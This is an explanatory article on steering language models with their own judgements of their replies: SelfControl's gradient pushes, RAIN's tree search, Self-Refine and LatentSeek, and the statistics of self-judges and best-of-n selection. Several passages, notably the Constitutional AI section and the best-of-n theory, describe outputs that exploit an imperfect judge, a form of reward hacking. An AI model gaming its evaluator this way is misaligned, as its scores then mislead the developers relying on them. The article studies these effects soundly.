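# Steering a language model by its own judgement of its behaviour, and how reliable that judgement is

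## What it means to steer a model by its own judgement

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. A model that can write a reply can usually also answer a question about it, and steering a model by its own judgement means using that answer to change what it writes. *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, where the goal is a happy reply to the sentence "The corner store, with your favorite candy, has new ownership." Without steering, the model may begin with "Oh no!" and end by saying how sad the news is. The researchers append "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" to the text and measure how strongly the model favours "Yes" as the next word. They use that measurement to alter the model's internal state, let it reply to the original sentence again, and repeat. The method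 doesn't require anyone to label replies as happy or sad or to retrain the model.

The guideline states the wanted behaviour in plain language, such as "the response is happy" or "the response is not toxic". The model is the generator when it writes a reply and the judge when it assesses whether the reply follows the guideline. When one model fills both roles, its verdict is a self-assessment. The verdict is a control signal if the output depends on it, but not if it is only recorded as a result. The method is training-free if all the steering happens during generation and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change.

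### From probabilities to a score

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a reply, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAIN* that a token is final once the model has produced it, and that one bad token can lead the rest of the reply astray.

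Between the text and the probabilities lie the hidden states, lists of numbers that the model computes for each token, layer by layer. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write out the last step. Call the final hidden state h. The model multiplies h by a fixed table of weights W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and adds a fixed list b. This gives one raw number per token. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each raw number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1:

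next-token probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are fixed during generation, so the hidden state h fully determines the probabilities. Adding a list of numbers u to h gives softmax(W(h + u) + b), which is generally a different distribution even though the weights are the same. The size of u is a poor guide to its effect. If u raises every raw number by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, but another u of the same size may make an unlikely token the most likely one.

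The same machinery can deliver a verdict. Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" by asking the model to complete a statement about the sentence's sentiment and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. Cai and colleagues do this with the model's own reply in place of the sentence. They read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the appended question and combine them into a suffix score:

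score = sigmoid(log P(Yes) − log P(No)) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.24, the score is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.24), or 0.2. For a guideline such as "the response is not toxic", the question may be whether the reply was toxic, in which case "No" takes the place of "Yes" in the formula.

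In this example, the other 0.70 of probability lies on tokens that are neither "Yes" nor "No", and the score ignores it. So 0.2 is the share of "Yes" in the combined probability of the two words, and it may not match the chance that the reply is happy. The score is more fine-grained than a written verdict, because it can differ between a slightly glum reply and a despairing one even when the verdict on both is "No". It also changes smoothly with the hidden states, so it is possible to calculate how to raise it.

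P(True) is a forerunner of the score. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* to study whether models can check their own answers. They had a model answer a question, showed it the question again with its answer as a "proposed answer", and offered the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A).

### What the score is for, and when it can be trusted

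There are four things one can do with the score.

- To choose among samples, the program lets the generator write several replies and keeps the one that scores highest.
- To search and back up, it scores unfinished replies, abandons a poor beginning and returns to an earlier point to try another continuation.
- To rewrite the text, it hands the generator its finished reply, often with a criticism that the judge has written, and asks for a new version.
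- To push the hidden states, it calculates which small change in them would raise the score, makes that change and lets the generator write again.

Methods can combine these approaches. SelfControl, by Cai and colleagues, picks the best-scoring of several replies before it computes its push, and RAIN, by Li and colleagues, combines search with backtracking. None of the four approaches requires the judge to be the same model as the generator. Entesari and colleagues also push hidden states, but their score comes from an external evaluator. They warn that optimising hard against an imperfect evaluator may favour outputs that exploit its faults over better ones.

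Steering a model by its own judgement works only if two conditions hold. First, the judgement must be accurate enough that good outputs generally score higher than bad ones. Otherwise, steering will have no effect or will make the outputs worse. Second, the model must not make the same errors when judging as it does when generating. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will write "Sydney" and then, for the same reason, give that answer a high score. Choosing or rewriting answers to raise the score won't correct the error, and if the model happens to write "Canberra", it will give that answer a lower score.

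The second condition is easy to overlook because a judge can do well on text from other sources and still fail on its own. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, where classification is hardest, or that the model may simply be overconfident about them. They also noted that a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish the tokens it wrote from the rest of its context. An external check, such as a human rating or unit tests for a program, does not rely on the generator, so it can catch errors that the generator and judge share. Another model can also serve as a check, though two models trained on much the same text may make some of the same mistakes.

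### Measuring a judge

Several metrics measure how good a judge is, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a generator writes ten replies under the guideline "the response is not toxic". Human raters find eight of them good and two bad. The judge scores each reply, and the program accepts those that score 0.5 or more.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
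| Human rating | good | good | good | good | good | bad | good | good | good | bad |
| Judge's score | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the human rating. The judge wrongly accepts reply 6 and wrongly rejects reply 9, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad replies that the judge accepts. It accepts one of the two bad replies, so the rate is 50%.

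A rule that gives every reply a score of 1 would also be 80% accurate, because it would be right about all eight good replies and wrong about both bad ones. Its false acceptance rate would be 100%, and it would be useless as a control signal, since there would be no higher-scoring reply to choose and no direction in which to push. If 99 replies in 100 were good, the rule would be 99% accurate. High accuracy on a mostly well-behaved model may therefore be very weak evidence that a judge can tell good replies from bad ones.

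Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend instead averaging the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and the share of bad outputs that it rejects. For the judge in the table this gives (7/8 + 1/2)/2, or about 0.69, and for the rule it gives 0.5, the same as a coin toss. They also compare two judges on 1,000 real outputs, of which 83 broke a safety policy. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 of the 83 and raised 69 false alarms. The judge with 85% accuracy missed only 20 but raised 133 false alarms. Balanced accuracy ranks the second judge higher, at 0.81 against 0.75. The extra false alarms are often acceptable in steering, because a false alarm tends to lead to another attempt, while a false acceptance lets the bad text stand.

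These figures all depend on the program's cutoff between accepting and rejecting, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a random good output scores above a random bad one, counting a tie as half. The table has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a good and a bad reply. Reply 10 scores below all eight good replies, and reply 6 scores below five of them, so the judge orders 13 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A perfect judge would score 1, while guessing gives 0.5, as does the rule that scores everything alike.

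Calibration is how closely a judge's scores match the actual frequency of good replies. If a judge is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the replies that it scores near 0.9 are good. To measure calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions by size into ten equally large groups, compare the predicted with the actual frequency in each, and average the gaps. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, AUROC would still be 0.81, but the best reply would score 0.485, so the program would reject all ten and accuracy would fall to 20%.

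The right metric depends on how the judge's scores are used. Choosing the best of several replies requires only that the judge rank them correctly, while a program that stops as soon as a score passes a threshold needs scores that mean the same thing across prompts. Even AUROC can overstate how well a judge chooses among replies, because researchers usually compute it over replies to many different prompts. A judge can then do well by telling easy prompts from hard ones, even if it can't rank five replies to the same prompt.

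Using the judge to measure the success of the steering can also mislead. Collot and colleagues show that when the true share of good outputs changes, the share the judge accepts changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rates for good and bad outputs. For the judge in the table, the multiplier is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375, so a real gain of 20 percentage points would appear as a gain of 7.5. The formula holds only while both acceptance rates stay constant. Steering pushes the generator towards outputs the judge accepts, which may raise the acceptance rate for bad outputs, and the measured share can then rise without any real gain.

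### Origin in Constitutional AI

The practice grew out of a training method described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), which the AI company Anthropic used to make a model less harmful without human labels for harmfulness. The researchers began with a model that helped even with harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it named an app that would do it. They had the model list what was harmful or illegal in its reply and then rewrite it, and the new version advised against the intrusion. They collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, each guided by one of 16 written principles, and trained a model on the results. In a second phase, a judge model chose the less harmful of two replies. Its probabilities for options (A) and (B) were used to train a preference model, a network that learns to score replies, and those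 scores served as the reward in further training.

Such signals already showed some problems. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1 and lost their calibration. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting them to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Too much training against the preference model also made the assistant answer harmful prompts too harshly, or pad its answers with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

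In Constitutional AI, the model's verdicts on its own replies shaped it during training. Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that this training could be skipped, because a model that can recognise its reply as harmful can use that verdict to guide the reply as it writes. In 2024, Cai and colleagues used the verdict to adjust the model's hidden states. With these methods, a developer can change the guideline by writing a new sentence, without retraining the model. But a developer who trains on self-assessments can test the finished model before release. When verdicts act during generation, the effect of a wrong one reaches the reader unless an external check catches it.

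## How the judgement is turned into control

SelfControl uses the suffix score to calculate a change in the prompt's hidden states. RAIN uses scores to decide which beginning of a reply to keep. Self-Refine uses written criticism instead of a score. LatentSeek changes the hidden states of the reply rather than those of the prompt.

### One round of SelfControl

The generator takes in the prompt only through the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, so altering those states can change the reply. SelfControl, by Cai and colleagues, does this in rounds:

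1. The generator writes several replies, and the program keeps the one with the highest suffix score.
2. The program appends the question to that reply and computes its suffix score, S.
3. It calculates the gradient of S with respect to the prompt's hidden states, H. The gradient has one entry for each number in H. Each entry is the rate at which S would change if that number rose slightly and the text of the reply stayed the same.
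4. It adds a multiple of the gradient to the hidden states: new H = H + γ × gradient, where γ is the step size.
5. The generator writes a new reply from the altered states. The program keeps the step only if the score has risen by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it multiplies the step size by a fixed factor and tries again.

Here is one round on the candy-store prompt, with invented figures and new replies. The first reply begins "Oh no!" and scores 0.2. The program calculates the gradient and tries a step size of 1. The resulting reply is "Oh no, I hope they keep the candy!", which scores 0.25. If the threshold is 0.1, a gain of 0.05 is too small, so the program doubles the step size. The generator now writes "How exciting, I can't wait to meet the new owners!", which scores 0.7. The program keeps the step, and the next round starts from the altered states with 0.7 as the score to beat.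 If no step size had passed, the program would have stopped.

The size of the raw gradient would be a poor guide to how hard to push. S is the sigmoid of log P(Yes) − log P(No), so by the chain rule its gradient is S(1 − S) times the gradient of that difference. The factor S(1 − S) is 0.16 when S is 0.2 but only about 0.01 when S is 0.01, so the worst replies would get some of the weakest pushes. The pseudo-code that Cai and colleagues published avoids this by rescaling the gradient to length 1 for each token in each layer, which leaves the step size to set the strength. As a side effect, the push on "the" is as long as the push on "candy", however little the score depends on "the". (The pseudo-code differentiates minus the score, so its push has to be subtracted to match the formula in step 4.)

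When the rounds are over, the generator writes the final reply from the altered states. By default, Cai and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the final reply is the one the program just accepted. Random sampling may produce a different reply, which the pseudo-code doesn't score.

A developer can combine guidelines by asking a separate question for each and averaging the gradients. Cai and colleagues tried this on the prompt "You decide to leave your stable job to start your own business", where they wanted the model to be neither afraid nor excited. Using two separate questions produced a linear combination of the pushes from each question alone. A single question about both feelings pushed the model in a different direction. Its only possible answers were that the model was both afraid and excited or that it was neither, so no answer fitted a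 reply that was excited but unafraid. The wording of a question can also shift what the judge assesses. The candy-store question is about the response, but the questions in the emotion experiments are about the model itself, such as "Are you sad?"

### Which passes use the altered states

SelfControl uses the same model to generate replies and judge them, but doesn't always run it with the altered states. In the pseudo-code, the altered model writes the replies, and the program calculates each new gradient at the altered states. The function that scores a trial reply uses the original model and gives it only the text of the prompt, the reply and the question. To filter training data for the prefix version of their method, Cai and colleagues compare the scores of the first and last replies, again using the uncontrolled model's states.

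This division matters because the gradient measures something slightly different from what the developer wants. A reply consists of discrete tokens, so the program can't differentiate through the writing of a new one and instead holds the old text fixed. In the candy-store example, the gradient is the direction that would most increase the model's tendency to answer "Yes" about the reply that begins "Oh no!" A push in that direction may also make the generator write more cheerfully, since the reply and the verdict both depend on the prompt's states, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this.

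The original model does the scoring, and the push doesn't affect it, so a new reply can raise the score only through its wording. If the altered model did the scoring, a push could pass the test simply by making the model answer "Yes" to gloomy replies. Scoring with the original model still misses errors that it makes both when writing replies and when scoring them, such as taking Sydney for the capital of Australia.

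Cai and colleagues also give an example of what the verdict depends on. They had the model play Merlin, who must stay hidden, in the game *The Resistance: Avalon*. The appended question asked whether the reply had avoided the word "Merlin". Before steering, the verdict drew heavily on the word "Merlin" in the reply in one attention head, a component through which a token draws on earlier tokens. After steering, the word no longer appeared. A model has hundreds of such heads, so this is only weak evidence about how verdicts arise in general.

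### Random vectors in place of the gradient

Cai and colleagues also tested how much the direction of the push matters. They replaced the gradient with random vectors but still used the score to set the step size. They then measured the toxicity of replies to toxic prompts with Perspective, an automated rater that gives less toxic text a lower score.

| Push | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 | 0.427 |
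| Gradient | 0.285 | 0.282 |
| Random vectors | 0.264 | 0.296 |

On Llama-2, the random vectors reduced toxicity more than the gradient did. On Mistral, they achieved about 90% of the gradient's reduction. These results would be very surprising if the reduction depended mainly on the direction of the push. Both models have 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, and with that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient (the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/64). A small random push therefore has almost no systematic effect on the score.

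A simpler explanation is that SelfControl works largely by producing varied replies and selecting among them. Any large enough push changes the reply, and the program keeps trying until the judge gives a reply a clearly higher score. If three in ten random pushes produced such a reply, the chance of at least one success in five tries would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Alternatively, disturbing the model's hidden states may make replies less toxic whatever the judge does, for example by diverting the model from a toxic continuation. Using random vectors with a fixed step size and no scoring would distinguish between the two explanations.

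Selection may also work unusually well for toxicity. Cai and colleagues say that choosing among samples can be enough for simple behaviours but becomes very inefficient for reasoning in several steps or for keeping secrets. A gradient could be more useful for those tasks, because random changes would rarely produce a good reply. In the toxicity test, though, the gradient showed no consistent benefit, and using the judge to accept or reject replies seems to matter more.

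### The prefix version and its running time

Every trial step in SelfControl requires a complete new reply and a judgement of it, and every round requires a gradient. To avoid this computation, Cai and colleagues train an add-on that imitates the results. It combines a trainable prefix that goes before every prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies what the model computes while its original weights stay fixed.

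The researchers first run SelfControl on a set of prompts and store the altered hidden states. They keep a result only if the last reply outscores the first by a set margin and the overall size of the altered states stays below a fixed multiple of the original size. They limit the size because states that drift too far may make the text less fluent. They then train the add-on to minimise the mean squared difference between the hidden states it produces and the stored ones. They start from 100 prompts, which yield up to 800 training examples, and use another 100 prompts for validation. Training fits on a single graphics card.

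The prefix version trains an add-on but leaves the model's original weights unchanged, and developers can remove the add-on at any time. For each new guideline, they have to run a new round of searches and train a new add-on, whereas SelfControl needs only a new question. They can use several add-ons together, for example to make a model both calmer and more helpful.

The self-assessment also happens earlier, when the training examples are filtered. No judge reads the replies once the add-on is in use, so a toxic reply to an unusual prompt is sent without another attempt. As with Constitutional AI, a developer can still test the result before release. If the judge consistently overrates some kind of bad reply, the filter will keep those examples and the add-on will learn to imitate them.

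Cai and colleagues compared the method's running time with those of two other ways of pushing hidden states, neither of which depends on a verdict about the reply. A Reading Vector is a fixed direction that researchers learn beforehand from contrasting statements. For a Contrast Vector, the program compares two opposite versions of each prompt, such as one telling the model it is happy about an event and one telling it that it isn't.

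| Method | Running time | Relative to no control |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 5.788 s | 1 |
| Reading Vector | 5.787 s | 1.0 |
| Contrast Vector | 20.408 s | 3.5 |
| SelfControl | 54.598 s | 9.4 |
| SelfControl, prefix version | 5.817 s | 1.0 |

A ninefold delay would be hard to accept in a chatbot, but it might not matter to a developer who runs SelfControl overnight to produce training data. Cai and colleagues tested this use by training a model on preference pairs that SelfControl had generated. Both versions of the method need access to the model's hidden states and gradients, which companies don't usually offer to customers who use a model over the internet.

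### RAIN: searching and rewinding

RAIN, by Li and colleagues, leaves the hidden states alone and controls which tokens become part of the reply. The name stands for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference. The program builds a tree whose root is the text that is already final. Each branch is a token set, a short run of tokens that could come next. The search goes as follows:

1. The generator proposes several token sets, and the program records how probable the model finds each one.
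2. The program moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each fork, until it reaches the end of a path.
3. The judge assesses the text up to that point.
4. The program uses the verdict to update every branch on the path.
5. The generator proposes continuations at the end of the path. The program attaches them to the tree and rewinds to the root for the next search.
6. After a minimum number of searches, the program checks whether the most-visited branch at the root has a high enough value. If so, or if the searches have run out, it adds that branch to the reply for good and begins again from the longer text.

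The judge receives the conversation and two options labelled (A) and (B), one that the assistant's response is harmless and the other that it is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. Models sometimes favour one label whatever it stands for, so the program asks twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averages the results. A judge that picks (A) both times gives +1 once and −1 once, which average to 0.

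The value v of a branch is the average score of all the texts explored so far that begin with it. If the judge scores "To rob a bank" at −1, the branch "To rob" gets a value of −1 after its first visit. That verdict may be premature, since the sentence could continue "is a serious crime". Later searches can correct the average, but only if the program returns to the branch. The rule for choosing branches in step 2 therefore leaves room for exploration. The program takes the branch with the highest value of

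v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where p is the branch's probability under the model, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all the branches at the fork, and c sets the weight of exploration. Li and colleagues set c to 2. Suppose one branch has a probability of 0.6, 15 visits and a value of 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.3, one visit and a value of 0. The formula gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.8 for the well-explored branch and 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the neglected one, so the next search goes to the neglected branch.

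Two further techniques make the search more efficient. When a branch receives a score, the program also applies that score to similar branches at the same fork, counting it as a fraction of a visit. And when all the branches at a fork have low values and resemble one another, the program adds a new one. RAIN's verdicts come from the same model that generates the text, but the search measures similarity with Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained model.

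The program bases its final choice on visits instead of value because a single lucky verdict can give a branch a high value. A branch collects many visits only if its value stays high as the program explores it, or if the model gave it a high probability at the start. The second case is a possible weakness, because visits tend to follow the model's original probabilities when the judge's verdicts don't separate good branches from bad ones.

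RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation on LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times on LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times on LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues note that the overhead shrinks as models get safer, presumably because more branches pass the threshold early. RAIN computes no gradients, so it needs about as much memory as ordinary generation.

RAIN also compared its search with plain selection, in which the judge chose among 500 complete replies. Selection took about 500 times as long as ordinary generation. It didn't make LLaMA 7B any more harmless, and it helped LLaMA 30B less than RAIN's search did. Selection had appeared to be enough in the random-vector test, but it failed with LLaMA 7B because that model's verdicts on harmfulness were barely better than guessing, and extra samples don't help if the judge can't rank them.

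### Self-Refine: criticism in words

SelfControl and RAIN both reduce the verdict to a number, whereas in *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had the model write its verdict out as feedback. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes a draft, comments on it, and uses the draft and comments to write a new one. The loop repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the quality of the output stops changing. The same model writes the drafts and the feedback, with no extra training. Madaan and colleagues report gains over single-draft generation on seven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

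For the candy-store reply, the feedback might be "The reply treats the new owner as bad news. Mention something to look forward to." A score of 0.2 contains no such advice. The loop also uses only text, so it works with models whose hidden states and probabilities are unavailable. Each round adds a comment and a complete rewrite, so more rounds require more computation.

SelfControl accepts a new reply only if it scores higher than the last one. The basic Self-Refine loop has no such check, so a new draft replaces the old one even if it is worse. The next criticism then starts from the worse draft, and errors can accumulate.

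### LatentSeek: pushing the reply's own states

*Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentSeek, which adjusts a model's hidden states to improve its answers to mathematics problems. Like SelfControl, LatentSeek leaves the weights unchanged and relies on the model's assessment of its own output, but it uses that assessment differently.

The model first writes a solution step by step. The program keeps the final-layer hidden states for the opening part of the solution, for example the first 20% of its tokens. The judge then gives the whole solution a reward between −1 and 0, where 0 is best. If the reward is too low, the program changes each stored state, reads a new token from it, and lets the model write the rest of the solution as usual. The program repeats this until the reward passes a threshold or it reaches a limit, typically ten rounds.

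SelfControl differentiates the verdict itself, tracing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" back through the model to the prompt. LatentSeek treats the reward R as a plain number and differentiates only the last step of generation, the one that turns a hidden state h into token probabilities. With the table of weights W from the formula softmax(Wh + b), the change for one token works out as

new h = h + η × R × (row of W for the token written − average row of W)

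Here η is the step size, and the average weights each row by the probability of its token. R is never positive, so the push moves the state away from the token the model wrote. The state moves far at a reward of −0.8, slightly at −0.1, and not at all at 0. The formula takes little compute and works with any source of rewards, including an external check that returns only right or wrong.

One reward applies to the whole solution, so if the judge rates it poorly, the program pushes every token in the opening part away from its current value, including those that were fine. The direction of each push depends only on which token the model wrote and the probabilities it gave the alternatives, so the judge determines only how far the program pushes and when it stops.

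Li and colleagues also tested random noise, which bears on the question that the random vectors raised about SelfControl. Adding noise to the initial hidden states gave an average accuracy of about 72% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73% for the ordinary solutions and 83% for LatentSeek. They conclude that LatentSeek's gains come from the gradient. However, they added the noise only once and had no judge select among results, so their test removed both the gradient and the selection, while Cai and colleagues removed only the gradient.

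Comparing two of their other tests is more informative. In one, they gave every solution a reward of −1, so the program never stopped pushing early. Accuracy was 63%, against 77% with the model's own rewards and 62% for the ordinary solutions in the same answer format. In the other, a perfect checker returned 0 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Until a solution is correct, the checker gives the same rewards as the constant −1, so with the same settings the pushes are also the same, but the program stops once the answer is right. Accuracy with the checker was 90%, averaged over two answer formats.

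Most of the gap between 63% and 90% must therefore come from knowing when to stop, which is a form of selection. Using the model's own rewards gives a result between the two because they are an imperfect stopping rule, agreeing with the correct answers in about 83% of cases. Li and colleagues didn't run the test that would show whether this explanation holds for self-assessment, which would apply random pushes repeatedly and use the model's own reward to decide when to stop.

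LatentSeek usually stops early. It averaged between 0.62 and 1.39 rounds per problem in each of the four combinations of problem set and answer format, so many first solutions passed without any push. Solutions that did change could be hard to read. When asked how far two trains had travelled, a model first answered 197.5 miles. After LatentSeek's pushes, its solution contained phrases such as "down step two andLet" but ended with the correct answer, 230. Li and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the best reasoning for a language model need not resemble human reasoning. A more ordinary explanation is that LatentSeek garbles the opening part by changing each token independently of its neighbours, and the model recovers when it writes the rest normally. In either case, a person checking the solution would find the written steps much less useful than the answer.

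## Theory: when an imperfect self-judgement can improve the output

SelfControl, RAIN and LatentSeek all rely heavily on selecting outputs that the judge rates highly. How much this helps depends on how often the generator succeeds and on how differently the judge rates good and bad outputs.

### A judge that answers Yes or No

Suppose a share p of the generator's outputs follow the guideline, and the judge accepts a share t of the good outputs and a share f of the bad ones. Of all outputs, pt are good and pass, while (1 − p)f are bad and pass. The share of accepted outputs that are good is therefore

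pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The odds form is simpler. Before judging, the odds that an output is good are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by t/f. So steering helps if t is greater than f, has no effect if they are equal, and does harm if t is smaller. Here are three judges for a generator with p = 0.6:

| Judge | t | f | t/f | Good among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 82% |
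| Close to guessing | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 62% |
| Shares the generator's errors | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 66% |

The judge with shared errors accepts good outputs as often as the discerning judge does, 90% of the time. But two-thirds of the bad outputs contain mistakes it cannot detect, and it accepts those at the same 90% rate. It accepts the other third 30% of the time, so f is 0.7 overall. Shared errors alone reduce the gain from 22 percentage points to 6.

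*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can reliably improve its output only if it is better at judging than at generating. The paper measures this by comparing the answer a model picks from its own candidates with a random one from the same set, which makes the claim true by definition. The claim would be false if it compared the accuracy of judging with the accuracy of generating. The judge that is close to guessing is right about only 52% of outputs and the generator gets 60% right, yet the judge's verdicts still improve the output slightly.

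The value of f depends on the generator as well as the judge. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined programs by 17 models, using the same sets of unit tests for each model. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of those by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to catch. So when a model judges its own output, a more capable model also has subtler mistakes to find.

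### More samples and more verdicts

Drawing more samples doesn't raise the percentages in the table. If the samples are independent, an output that the discerning judge accepts has an 82% chance of being good, whether it was the first output or the fiftieth. Extra samples only make it more likely that the judge accepts something. Iyengar gives the exact chance of ending up with a good output after N samples, counting it as a failure if the judge accepts none:

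chance of success = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that at least one sample passes. With the discerning judge, success rises from 54% with one sample to 72% with two and 81% with five. With the judge that shares the generator's errors, it rises from 54% to 64% and then levels off at 66%. If the program sends a rejected output when nothing passes, success starts at 60% with both judges, but each still approaches its own ceiling.

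When prompts differ in difficulty, extra samples can make the accepted outputs worse on average. Suppose the generator succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest, and the discerning judge checks every output. With one sample per prompt, 75% of the accepted outputs are good. With unlimited samples, every prompt gets an accepted output, and the share that are good falls to 61% because many more of the accepted outputs answer hard prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in the selection of training data.

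This matters when a bad output does harm. In the example, if a bad output does as much harm as a good one does good, the average benefit is highest with two samples per prompt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a similar pattern on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the model was weak and bugs were very harmful, it could be zero.

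Asking the judge more than once can raise the ceiling, but only if its mistakes vary between verdicts. If the discerning judge gives three independent verdicts and the majority decides, it accepts 97% of good outputs and 22% of bad ones, and the ceiling rises from 82% to 87%. If it instead accepts the same 30% of bad outputs every time, the ceiling stays at 82%. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to accept that answer each time.

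When f is above one half, taking a majority vote over several verdicts can lower the ceiling, even if the verdicts are independent. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.7, a majority vote over three verdicts raises t to 0.97 and f to 0.78, and the ceiling falls from 66% to 65%. As more verdicts are added, the vote approaches accepting everything, and the ceiling falls towards 60%, the level without steering. Iyengar proves that extra verdicts lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply f by a larger factor than t.

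Both cases occur in Iyengar's data, which contain verdicts by eight judge models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. Using nine verdicts instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics, but raised it on 86% of the science questions in GPQA. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so using several models does not rule out shared errors.

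### Choosing the highest score

A program may instead keep the reply with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The more replies it draws, the closer the winner lies to the top of the judge's scale, so the judge's accuracy there becomes decisive. Suppose that a typical set of 200 replies looks like this:

| Score | Replies | Good replies | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
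| 0.7 to 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Below 0.7 | 96 | 29 | 30% |

The judge works fairly well overall, with an AUROC of about 0.78 if replies in the same band count as ties. But it overrates a few replies, perhaps ones padded with the reassuring stock phrases that appeared in Constitutional AI. If the program draws n replies and picks one at random from the highest band that contains any, the chance that its choice is good changes as follows:

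| Replies drawn | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen reply is good | 60% | 74% | 82% | 78% | 49% | 34% |

The chance eventually approaches 25%, the share of good replies in the top band. If the program instead accepted the first reply to score at least 0.7, that reply would have an 87.5% chance of being good, because 91 of the 104 replies that pass this cutoff are good. This chance doesn't depend on how many replies the program draws.

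Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They describe four patterns as n grows: the quality of the chosen reply may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem rules out more than one turning point for any measure of quality, but it needs the extra condition that quality turns at most once as the score rises. Without that condition, there can be two turning points. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 scored above all the others in the example and was always good. The chance of choosing a good reply would rise to 82%, fall to about 27% at around 250 replies and then climb towards 100%.

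Errors in a score do damage when they are more common among the outputs that selection favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which a judge overrates every output by the same amount. The judge still ranks the outputs perfectly, so choosing the highest score still selects the best one.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring good replies and the highest-scoring bad ones. Suppose the score is log P(Yes) − log P(No), the value before the sigmoid, which has no upper limit. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for good replies and mean 0 for bad ones. If bad replies also have a standard deviation of 1, then with p = 0.6 a reply that scores 1 has a 71% chance of being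 good, and one that scores 4 has a 98% chance. If bad replies have a standard deviation of 2, the chance is 77% at a score of 1 and 20% at a score of 4.

The second case is plausible for self-assessment, because bad replies range from obvious failures to mistakes that look right to the judge. In the first case more samples always help, but *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that each further unit of score requires multiplying the number of samples by a larger factor than the last.

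### How much a score's errors can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a target. For qualities between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

C × log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

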